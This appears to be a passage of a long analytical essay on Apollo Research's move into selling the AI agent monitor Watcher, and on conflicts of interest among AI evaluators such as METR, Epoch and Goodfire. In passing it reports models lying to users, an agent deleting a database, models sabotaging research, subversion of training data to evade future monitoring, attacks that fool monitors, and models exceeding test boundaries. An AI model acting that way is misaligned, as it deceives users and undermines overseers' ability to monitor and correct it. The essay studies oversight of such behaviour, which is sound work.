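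Apollo Research already does similar work. In July 2026 it compared 16 language models as monitors, using three sets of agent records and five kinds of failure, according to *Apollo's product vision* (2026). Apollo's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) also proposes finding out which causes of scheming will shrink and which will grow as developers train larger models. If customers' accidents come mostly from causes that shrink, lessons from those accidents won't be useful for long.

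Even good results would leave some doubt, because an agent that researchers trained to sabotage may be clumsier than one that learned to deceive on its own. In January 2026 Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious candidate for a safety product and expected its lessons to carry over well, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

### Where customers' problems meet extreme risks

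Hobbhahn accepts that much of what customers want has little to do with extreme risks, but he sees some overlap. The same method can solve both kinds of problem. A company that has built a reliable monitor for leaked passwords, for example, could adapt it to look for deception. Some ordinary precautions also work against dangerous AI. Limits on what employees can access protect a firm from a malicious employee, and they would restrict a misaligned agent too.

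Common problems recur often enough that a company can quickly find out whether its solution works. Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power, which at first needed scientific discoveries and suited universities, then needed large-scale manufacturing and suited companies. He thinks that in some areas of safety, customer feedback is now at least as informative as ordinary research. He points out that since late 2024 researchers have seen mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted, and that ordinary users sometimes encounter them too, as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database.

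Watcher, Apollo Research's monitoring product, covers both safety problems and quality problems. When Apollo launched it, the company reported that the failures it had seen in coding agents included strategic lies to users and "sloppy code". Lies are close to what Apollo studies, but sloppy code is mainly a quality problem. The more effort Apollo spends on quality problems, the weaker its safety argument for the product becomes.

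Hobbhahn also expects companies to get real-world data that they would struggle to get otherwise. But a commenter on his post pointed out that the best examples of misalignment may contain a customer's private code, which makes them hard to share. Apollo said in May 2026 that it planned to publish risk reports based on large-scale use of agents. The monitoring research Apollo Research had listed by mid-October was about how to build, test and attack monitors. Judging by the titles, none of it reported on what customers' agents had done. Such a report would be some of the best evidence that the product contributes to the research.

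### How much capital the research needs

Hobbhahn estimates that one could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work, well above what Apollo's early donors gave. Even the low end is more than four times the larger of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo. He envisions largely automated systems that design evaluations, run monitors, and search for weaknesses in AI models. In January 2026, he conceded that these systems still needed too much human help to use that much computing well.

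Apollo's use of AI suggests that its costs are rising. Its staff run around 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents, according to Apollo Research's job advert *Security Engineer*. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year. The real cost could be much lower, because developers charge less for text a model has recently processed and sometimes give evaluators free use.

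Redwood Research and METR have both raised sums within Hobbhahn's range while remaining nonprofits, though Apollo might not have managed the same.

Capital raised for a product won't necessarily pay for other research. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes the best outcome of the monitoring agenda as learning how to spend $10–100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents. Even that would do little to explain why models scheme.

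### Whether ordinary companies would act too late

If safety products are profitable, other companies will presumably build them, and people who care about safety could work on something the market neglects. Hobbhahn replies that somebody has to create the market first, or it could take years to develop. He also thinks most people who understand the risks work at nonprofits or AI developers, so a purely commercial firm would struggle to build good tools. Such a firm would respond to failures its customers had already suffered, but a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time.

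He also gave a reason buyers may tolerate some misalignment. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group with a podcast, that AI systems are so valuable that companies will test how much misalignment they can get away with. He cited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, both on sale at the time, as models that lied quite blatantly.

*AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once safety is a product, paying for it becomes a budget decision, and that large organisations are good at weighing risks against rewards. This is plausible for a risk such as a deleted database, because the firm that buys the monitor would bear the loss. But most of the harm from an extreme risk would fall on other people, so no single firm has enough reason to pay to prevent it.

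Commercial firms have not been late to address everyday accidents. Anthropic's auto mode came out only five weeks after Watcher, and other companies followed. Hobbhahn's claim is stronger for deception, which few of these firms emphasise. But if few customers ask for protection against deception, selling it won't earn Apollo much money either. Apollo would then have to fund its work on deception by selling accident prevention, where it has plenty of competitors.

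### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn's main warning about his own proposal is that a company can get "pulled sideways" into work that makes more money and does less good. A company might sell safety evaluations to AI developers, who then offer more money for tests of how capable their models are, or for tasks to train them on. A monitor that finds an agent's mistakes can also help developers make the agent more capable. Or a company might have too few AI developers as customers to stay in business, and end up building whatever ordinary businesses want, with no clear argument that this will help make future AI safer.

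The last of these dangers is the closest to Apollo's situation, because Apollo has sold to ordinary businesses from the start. *Forward Deployed Engineer (Product)*, an Apollo job advert from August 2026, describes an engineer who would spend about 40% of their time installing Watcher and fitting it to customers' systems, 30% on trials for potential customers, and 30% on support. One sample project is to win back a customer whose engineers are annoyed by false alarms and whose head of security is questioning the renewal.

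This is normal work for a company that sells business software, and nothing in the advert suggests that Apollo is helping to make AI more capable. Its stated goal is still to reduce the probability of catastrophic incidents and publish research on how to control agents. But dissatisfied customers complain immediately, so product work may take priority over research on deception, which can fall six months behind without anyone complaining.

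Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, which could make such a drift hard to notice. He distrusts, for example, the argument that building monitors for failures unrelated to safety teaches a company to build better monitors in general. This may well be true, but it could justify almost any feature a customer requests. Apollo could guard against this by announcing in advance what would make it change course. For example, it might say that it will stop adding such features if two years of customers' records have not helped it catch staged deception.

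Another commenter thought safety founders worried too much about being drawn away from safety work. Successful start-ups often change their product until they find one that sells, and a company with money and a large team can then build something better for safety. But this depends on the founders still wanting to make the less profitable product once they have a profitable one, and on their investors letting them.

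### Whether monitors make AI more profitable

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post who was considering building safety monitors raised the more basic objection that what people call a safety monitor may in practice just make AI reliable enough for businesses to use. Without monitors, firms might use AI less, and developing it would be less profitable. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same product.

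Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors could make some uses of AI more effective. But he thought they were very unlikely to speed up the development of frontier models, because hundreds of people at AI developers already work on that full time. He also saw little harm in other companies writing software faster. He said that Apollo had considered the question in depth before deciding to build monitors, and had judged the risk low and the benefits high.

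The commenter replied that the main concern was money, since better monitors would make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. Hobbhahn's argument about technical progress doesn't address this concern. If a firm that spends $1 million a year on agents is reassured by a monitor and spends 20% more, the AI developer receives an extra $200,000, which is several times the cost of Watcher's checks. Apollo promotes this kind of reassurance on its Watcher blog, in a post called "let engineers move fast—without compromising security".

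A third commenter considered the same effect an advantage. If safety work makes AI more valuable to its users, companies will pay for it voluntarily, and more people and money will go into safety. How much this helps depends on whether the safety work keeps up with the more powerful AI that the extra revenue pays for.

Watcher itself probably has little effect on developers' revenue, because most programmers can already get a monitor from Anthropic or OpenAI. By the same reasoning, it prevents fewer accidents than it would if those monitors did not exist. Apollo therefore can't treat Watcher's effect on AI spending as negligible and also claim full credit for the accidents it stops. Apollo's best defence is that Watcher improves safety in ways that the developers' own monitors do not, and whether that is true again depends on how well Watcher deals with deception.

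### Elicit, Conjecture and Goodfire

After Ought sold its research assistant to Elicit, the charity soon spent so little that nearly all further work had to happen at the company or elsewhere. Hobbhahn wants safety products to speed up safety more than they speed up AI in general. A research assistant is hard to defend by that standard because it helps anyone who uses it, including people trying to make AI more powerful. It might still do a lot of good in another way, by helping people reason from better evidence.

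Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021, hoped to use commercial investment to expand research on aligning AI with human intentions. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. In early 2023, it released Verbalize, a tool that turns speech into text and has no obvious connection to alignment. A group of critics estimated that year that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products, and worried that the company had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety.

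The critics also cited an unnamed safety researcher, who recalled Conjecture's chief executive saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. Conjecture's response appeared with the criticism, but outsiders can't check what investors heard. If the story is true, investors were paying for research without realising it, and might have demanded products once they found out.

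Conjecture also changed its research, dropping much of its interpretability work in favour of "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in human-like ways. Many of its interpretability researchers then left, including Lee Sharkey, who was soon advising the interpretability team at Apollo. Commercial pressure may not have caused the change in research, since Conjecture was more excited about the new work.

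Two of Apollo's co-founders later joined Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Hobbhahn lists Goodfire as an example of a company with AGI safety products, but a critic of evaluators describes it as a start-up that uses interpretability to make AI more capable, citing its stated mission of building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". A defender of Goodfire in the same discussion wished it did less capabilities work but thought the critic's description was unfair. In the defender's view, people who understand a model's internal workings can make it both safer and more useful, and Goodfire should be judged by the research it publishes.

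Both descriptions could be accurate, because the same method can serve either purpose. Suppose researchers find the part of a model that becomes active when its answer is uncertain. They could use it to warn people when the model states such an answer confidently, or to train the model to give better answers. Developers would probably pay more for the training. Goodfire's published research can show what the method does, but one would have to see the company's contracts to learn which use earns it money.

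### Apollo's research before and after the change

In its January announcement, Apollo Research promised to keep expanding its research. In the six months before the announcement, it evaluated four models or groups of models for developers' system cards, three for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. In the six months after, it completed five such evaluations, four for OpenAI and one for Meta, and declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. The increase may only reflect how often developers released models, but Apollo kept testing them while selling a product.

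Apollo's record on research papers is more mixed. Its featured work on scheming includes a September 2025 paper, written with OpenAI, about training models not to scheme. The next featured paper, the study of reward-seeking, came ten months later, in July 2026. Apollo's research on monitors grew faster in that time, with a research agenda in May, three studies in July, and an account of attacking OpenAI's monitor in October. The gap between the scheming papers is weak evidence that the product displaced anything, because such papers take months to write and Apollo chooses which ones to feature.

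Apollo was already interested in monitors before it became a company. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advert from October 2025, offered work on safety evaluations, the science of scheming, or control and monitoring. An older Apollo advert mentions an interpretability team, but the 2025 advert did not list interpretability. So Apollo seems to have moved away from interpretability before the conversion, and the product can't easily explain that change.

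Five of the six evaluations team members named in the older advert were still among the 37 staff on Apollo Research's *About* page in July 2026. The product team has grown quickly. An early Apollo Research advert names only two product engineers working with Hobbhahn, but by late August 2026 the team had nine people: five engineers, three research scientists, and someone in charge of sales and marketing. Eight of the nine were on the July staff list and made up about a fifth of it.

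Whether Apollo's product work is a loss for safety research depends on what the nine people on the product team would have done otherwise. If the three research scientists would have studied scheming and the other six would not have worked on safety, a third of the team's work would have to carry over to more capable AI for the team to contribute as much to future safety as the three scientists would have alone. If all nine would have worked on safety anyway, nearly all of the team's work would have to carry over. Investors funded the product work, and Apollo probably could not have hired all nine without that money.

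The product also takes up some of the chief executive's time. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist (Control)*, a job advert from about the start of September, describes Hobbhahn as leading the monitoring work. At an organisation this small, that could matter as much as moving several researchers to the product. But he also testified to the Senate about scheming that month, and Apollo says it committed six evaluators in November to a four-month pilot inside OpenAI.

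In August, Apollo Research was still advertising for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a job that had been open for more than six months. Apollo might keep the advert open permanently to attract good candidates, or it might be struggling to find them, so the advert is better evidence of what Apollo wants to do than of how much research it is doing.

So far, Apollo appears to have added a product without replacing its research. But less than a year has passed, and Apollo can afford to do both because it has just raised money from investors. Doing both will be harder if that money runs low and Apollo has to choose between paying a researcher who studies scheming in AI models and paying an engineer who could keep a large customer.

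### From "AGI safety" to "AI security"

In July 2026, Apollo Research's "About" page listed "AGI safety tools to monitor and secure frontier AI agents" among the things Apollo was building. By September, the page referred to "an AI security tool" instead. By late November, the careers page, *Careers at Apollo*, combined the two, describing "an AI security product to ensure frontier models are aligned".

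The simplest explanation for the change is marketing. Security departments have budgets for security products, but their staff may never have heard of AGI safety. The change suggests that Apollo wants to be understood by those buyers, but it does not show that anyone at Apollo has started doing different work.

Apollo has only partly replaced "safety" with "security" in its public wording. In its January product vision, it already wrote of making AI agents "more safe and secure". Its advert for a control researcher, published around the time of the new wording, still invited people to join an "AGI safety product team". The advert described the aim of the monitoring research as turning computing power into "safety at scale", while Apollo's home page uses the phrase "scalable security". On its careers page, Apollo still asks applicants for a genuine motivation to work on AI safety, including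 scheming.

New wording could still affect the work later if it changes how Apollo judges success. A security tool succeeds if it prevents its customers' accidents and break-ins, but an AGI safety tool must also help with AI that does not exist yet. Engineers who join to build a security tool may reasonably see little point in a feature no customer has requested.

Apollo's product plans are a better check for drift. In January it intended to start with single agents, then protect teams of agents, in which one might sabotage a project after a disagreement. Eventually it wanted to design institutions for whole companies of agents, so that their incentives would not teach them to hide failures. If customers keep paying for better control of single coding agents and Apollo never reaches the later stages, demand will have diverted the product from this plan.

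## Whether evaluators can stay independent of the companies they test

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can hire a different evaluator for its next model, or give the same one less time to test it. It can also remove evidence from the report as confidential, or offer the lead researcher a job. If the evaluator sells software that runs on the developer's models, the developer may be able to charge more for them. An investor who owns part of both companies might question what the evaluator would gain from a damaging report. An evaluator that expects these responses may soften its findings before the developer does anything.

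A policy on fees addresses only one of the pressures on an evaluator's independence. Apollo's conversion to a public-benefit corporation added investors and a product. Before converting, Apollo already depended on developers for access, as every evaluator of unreleased models does, and its staff could leave to work for those developers.

### Apollo's four rules

Apollo Research published four rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025, less than three months before it launched Watcher. They come from a longer internal policy, so Apollo may have other rules that it hasn't published.

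Apollo has a rule against taking work if the pay depends on the result, but a developer can still hire another evaluator next time. In the year around its conversion, Apollo completed nine evaluations for system cards, seven of them for OpenAI. Apollo doesn't publish its income, so these counts don't show how much of it comes from OpenAI. Still, Apollo would lose most of its system-card work if OpenAI chose another evaluator, and Apollo's staff know this even if no one at OpenAI mentions it.

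Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule doesn't explicitly cover investments from those organisations' employees, or from a venture fund that also owns shares in a developer. White Circle, a Paris company that sells a similar kind of monitor, has OpenAI's head of developer experience among its backers. Apollo has named the investors in its seed round, which lets outsiders look for such overlaps. The rule also wouldn't apply if a developer bought Watcher for its own programmers, because the payment would be neither a grant nor an investment.

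Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation of that company. This works well for a researcher who still owns stock from an old job at OpenAI, but not for employees' financial interest in Apollo itself. Any employee who owns Apollo stock gains when Apollo sells its monitor, Watcher, which competes with monitors made by companies that Apollo evaluates. Apollo can't exclude all of those employees from its evaluations. The rule also might not cover a researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year, because that may not count as a financial interest.

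The remaining rule, and the broadest, is that Apollo won't accept work that would misrepresent its research. But an accurate report can still mislead if the developer allowed tests only where its model does well, so Apollo has to judge when a restriction goes too far. Its refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that it is willing to turn a developer down. It also publishes results that developers wouldn't advertise. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores, and outperformed the human baselines. A developer can probably accept this finding more easily than a finding that its model has actually schemed, because the ability to sabotage code comes partly from skill at coding.

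METR promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest that it couldn't remove. Apollo's four published rules contain no such promise, but Apollo could add one. It could then begin a report on OpenAI by telling readers that Apollo sells a competing monitor and how much OpenAI paid for the work. Readers could decide for themselves how much to discount the findings.

### A client that is also a supplier and a competitor

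Apollo evaluates Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and competes with the monitors in their coding agents, but it also needs developers' models to run Watcher. According to Apollo Research, a firm that hosts Watcher on its own servers must have accounts with Anthropic and Google for the standard setup and can also use OpenAI's models. When Apollo hosts Watcher, it presumably pays for model access itself, which would make it a customer of companies whose models it tests.

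Apollo could cope fairly well if one supplier of models raised its prices, because Watcher can combine models from different companies. The coding agents are harder to replace, because a monitor for Claude Code has to connect to Claude Code. Luthien has already learned how much a change in Anthropic's terms can hurt a small company that builds on its products. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has ever threatened Apollo with such a change, and threatening an evaluator would look terrible if it became public. A developer could also harm Watcher by redesigning its agent for unrelated reasons, and Apollo would then have to ask for help from a company it might be about to criticise.

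Apollo says it works directly with the teams behind both built-in monitors so that Watcher fits with them as they change. It has also tested both monitors for their makers by attacking them, so it knows a good deal about how its competitors' products fail. OpenAI's published contract excerpts restrict how assessors can use such knowledge. Assessors can reuse their own work for research, publication and teaching, but not commercially. The excerpts come from agreements on testing models before release, and Apollo's contracts may differ.

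If Apollo's contracts contain the same clause, the company can't build a technique it developed in a paid test of OpenAI's models into Watcher. That protects OpenAI but weakens Hobbhahn's argument for having a product, because he expects research and product work to inform each other. The clause most restricts tests on unreleased models, which are often the most informative. But researchers can't forget what they have learned, so someone who knows that a certain disguise fools OpenAI's monitor will surely wonder whether it fools Watcher.

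Selling a competing monitor makes Apollo's judgments harder to trust, even if they are right. If Apollo reports that OpenAI's monitor misses many attacks, OpenAI can answer that Apollo wants to sell OpenAI's customers its own monitor, Watcher. A favorable report would give those customers less reason to buy Watcher. Apollo has a separate product team, which helps, but Hobbhahn leads the monitoring work and also runs the company.

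Apollo Research's home page advertises Watcher alongside praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zaremba calls Apollo "the best place in the world for conducting scheming research". Both men are well placed to judge, and they are praising Apollo's research, not Watcher. But Apollo is using the good opinion of a company it tests to attract applicants and customers, and losing that opinion would be embarrassing. That risk did not stop Apollo's head of research from publicly criticising OpenAI around early December, when the praise was still on the page.

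### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

An evaluator that takes no fees from AI companies can still rely on them for free access to their models. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens. METR doesn't give a dollar value for the tokens. If an evaluator received 100 billion free tokens a month, and the usual price was $1 per million, they would be worth $1.2 million a year.

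METR has about $71 million in new commitments from donors, so it could pay for the tokens it now gets free. But it can get access to unreleased models only from their developers.

METR has also become stricter about donors. It was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now bans all such gifts, and the ban could be expensive, because these employees are among the people most likely to be both rich and worried about AI.

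Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI and builds tests for comparing models, accepts work from AI developers and lists most of it. Its *Funders* page lists three projects for OpenAI. The first, in 2024 and 2025, was developing FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, so OpenAI supported the development of a test that people use to compare its models with its competitors'. The other two, both in 2026, were an audit of FrontierMath's data and a system for checking answers to open problems. The page also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic.

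Epoch discloses the size of most large donations but not of its contracts, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It probably gets far more of its money from donors than from developers. The grants it lists from Coefficient Giving since 2022 total about $47.8 million, nearly half of it from October 2026. But without the value of the contracts, outsiders can't calculate what share of Epoch's income comes from the companies it measures.

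Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors' money doesn't subsidise a company. Apollo also asks for market rates, despite having a different legal form. The main difference is that Epoch reinvests all its profit in its mission, whereas Apollo could eventually pay some to shareholders.

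Epoch also chooses to invest some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, as part of a diversified portfolio. If AI advances quickly, those shares should rise, and Epoch will have more to spend when its work matters most. This hedge is sensible, but it means Epoch gains when investors are excited about AI, and its own findings can add to that excitement. Any one report presumably has a tiny effect on the portfolio's value, but a reader may still find it odd that an organisation measuring an industry owns shares in it.

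### Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI

Apollo's work inside OpenAI is the best-documented example of how an evaluator negotiates for access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They are looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to weaken the training or controls intended to make it or its successors behave as they should. For instance, a model that helps prepare training data might add examples that make the next model harder to monitor.

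Apollo wants to find out whether OpenAI's training rewards such behaviour, and whether well-designed tests can provoke it. It will also look for cases that have already occurred in internal use at OpenAI, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI is probably paying, since it offers to pay all its assessors and Apollo generally asks for the market rate.

The six evaluators can consult relevant code and training data, records of some training runs, and intermediate versions of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Testers of finished models normally get far less. But the access covers only the models, periods and questions that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it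 has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Since almost everything inside an AI developer is somebody's intellectual property, Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the main terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

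The terms on conversations with employees are stricter. Say an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off during one week of training. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If the logs for that week fall outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not learn that it concerned a monitor. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because engineers can be wrong about things they heard from colleagues, but the rule can also let OpenAI keep a true account out of the report.

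These terms are still better than the ones two nonprofit evaluators accepted a few months earlier. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to study its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers worked on devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI later said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

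METR and Redwood do not sell monitors, but their legal form and refusal of fees did not get them better terms than Apollo later negotiated. Timing may explain the improvement in the November agreements, which came after the public argument over the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had more to gain from appearing open.

### What the critics of the pilot object to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups OpenAI signed up can read its internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said employees matter because they can tell evaluators what information is missing. An evaluator who asks for training logs has to know which logs exist, and the person who knows may not be on OpenAI's list of approved contacts. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

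Even approved employees may be cautious about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the break-in. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but OpenAI employees will probably remember them when deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator's question. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

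That investigation also shows how too little time can weaken an evaluation. The investigators got two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had far worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the investigators acknowledged the evaluation's weakness in their own report.

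OpenAI negotiates separately with each group, on terms that differ a good deal. METR may choose what to look for within one large training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, and noted that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He was still glad the pilots were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start them.

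OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. A charity has no shareholders who could profit from such a sale. When an evaluator does have shareholders, a developer can gain more from buying it than from being criticized by it, and the owners could become very rich by staying on good terms with the developer. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that money isn't its only motive. Apollo has had shareholders since its seed round, so it could one day receive a similar offer.

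Apollo has also worked with OpenAI for longer than most evaluators have. Together they studied training methods intended to stop models from scheming, and Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, so it may have to judge methods it helped study. Accountants worry about a similar problem when a firm audits books it helped prepare. But Apollo's knowledge of those methods is also an advantage, because an evaluator new to them might spend much of the four months learning how they work. Apollo and OpenAI also found in their joint work that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward more, which was not good news for OpenAI.

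AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A cool-off period normally makes someone wait before taking a job that would create a conflict, so it is less useful when the competitor is inside the evaluator's own company. Apollo's team will see some of OpenAI's monitoring systems, and another team at Apollo builds a monitor, Watcher. Because Apollo sells Watcher, OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to show Apollo less, which would make the evaluation worse even if nobody at Apollo misused a secret.

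### Who reports the results

Developers often control which facts a report can disclose, even when they don't control its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. This process lets METR study models that the public can't see and lets companies be frank without publishing everything they share. But if a company doesn't approve an awkward fact for release, readers have to take METR's word for any conclusion based on it.

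OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing abilities. An evaluator has a reason to keep quiet about such incidents even if it has no wish to please the developer, because the mistake may be partly its own. The developer also has a reason, because its model went beyond the test's boundaries. In this case the testers found the problem and OpenAI published it, but that depended on both being willing to disclose it.

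Government evaluators have no shareholders, but they need access to models as much as other evaluators do. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on its GPT-5.5 model, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious attempt to get help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

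| Organisation | Legal form | Money from AI developers | Other ties | Example of a limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | PBC | Generally asks for market rates | Watcher uses developers' models and competes with their monitors | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Nonprofit | None | Significant free use of models | Companies approve which non-public facts it discloses |
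| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Contracts with several developers | Owns semiconductor and AI shares | Some government consulting stays private |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Not stated | Follow-on work planned with OpenAI | Can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Company | Not stated | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Not stated | Works with Google DeepMind on safety | Could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards |

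### The charge that no evaluator is independent

The critic who objected to Goodfire's mission also argues that Apollo, METR and the UK institute all depend on AI developers, who decide whether an evaluator gets access, when it gets it, and what it must keep secret. Apollo is a company, METR is a charity and the UK institute is part of a government, so changing an evaluator's legal form wouldn't end that dependence. The critic thinks an auditor should have power over the company it audits, and complains that evaluators instead display developers' names as proof of success.

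The most serious evidence comes from anonymous insiders, who told the critic that they would lose access to the models if they publicly said or did anything against AI developers. The critic doesn't say how many people said this or where they worked. It is also unclear whether a developer had ever threatened to cut off access or the insiders only assumed it would. An assumed threat may affect an evaluator's behaviour about as much as a real one, but the difference matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame.

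The critic also points to careers and friendships. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. A couple of Apollo's staff came from OpenAI, and another left for Google DeepMind. The head of safety at the American government's institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Such links are to be expected in a small field. METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for a developer, because few others understand how the models are trained. Former employees can also become critics of AI developers, and Apollo's first mission director, who left OpenAI, is now one of the better known.

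The critic advises ControlAI, which campaigns to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and recommends the group as a better use of evaluators' money and time, so the critic has an interest in the outcome. The critic may also have joined ControlAI because of these views, in which case the connection is little evidence of whether the views are correct.

Recent events suggest that evaluators can criticise developers. Apollo's head of research complained publicly about OpenAI within weeks of the pilot's announcement. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, which worried people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. But Apollo and METR are well known, and a developer could hardly drop either without attracting attention. A small evaluator that lost access after an unwelcome report might go unnoticed, and outsiders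 would see no sign of a problem if it softened the report to keep its access.

Evaluators could provide better evidence by publishing the date of each request for access, a general description of it and the developer's answer. If a developer granted nine of an evaluator's ten requests before a critical report and only four of the next ten, that would support the critic's charge. A few such records wouldn't prove it, because the later requests might have been for more sensitive material, but they would be more useful than anonymous testimony. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its pilot may allow it to publish something similar.

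People who replied to the critic disagreed about what the personal ties imply. One argued that financial regulators also hire from the banks they regulate, because expertise is scarce, and that it is better to criticise particular decisions than associations between people. The critic answered that people conceal their decisions, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence too. Another commenter, taking a middle position, said that evaluators and developers belong to much the same social circle and share many beliefs, so a competent evaluator from outside would be very valuable, whether or not anyone inside has behaved badly. A new legal form or a ban on fees would not bring in such an outsider.

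Another reply was that dependent evaluators are still useful, because lawmakers will find it easier to require outside testing if organisations already exist that know how to do it. The critic thinks these organisations instead attract people and money that could have gone into campaigning for the laws. The critic also thinks they shift the burden of proof from developers, who should have to show that their work is safe, to outsiders, who are left to show that a model is dangerous.

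Apollo Research's recent proposals partly address this last point. Apollo wants developers to make specific claims about safety, which embedded evaluators then verify. OpenAI describes the pilot as an assessment of four such claims, including that training did not encourage subversion. The developer therefore has to claim that its model is safe. But a real burden of proof would also count unanswered questions against the developer. If Apollo can't verify a claim because OpenAI withheld the evidence, Apollo can say so in its report, but OpenAI can still carry on with the model.

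### Access by agreement and access by law

ITPro reports that OpenAI connects the pilot with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator has to negotiate for every log and every interview. The critic complains that no law requires independent audits and action on their findings. One defender of evaluators responded by listing AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. The defender believes evaluators' work helped bring about this regulation, but didn't say which of the laws, if any, lets an evaluator demand evidence that a developer refuses to provide.

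Some public officials can obtain information from AI companies without their consent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the break-in at Hugging Face. He can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents, even if it disputes his conclusions. An evaluator with a similar legal right could publish an unwelcome report without risking its access to the next model.

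An evaluator with a guaranteed right to see the evidence would have less reason to worry about access, but it might still fear losing the contract. If a law required developers to hire an auditor but let them choose which one, a developer could look for the most lenient, which would give the evaluator more reason to worry about its fees.

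## Earlier research institutes that became companies

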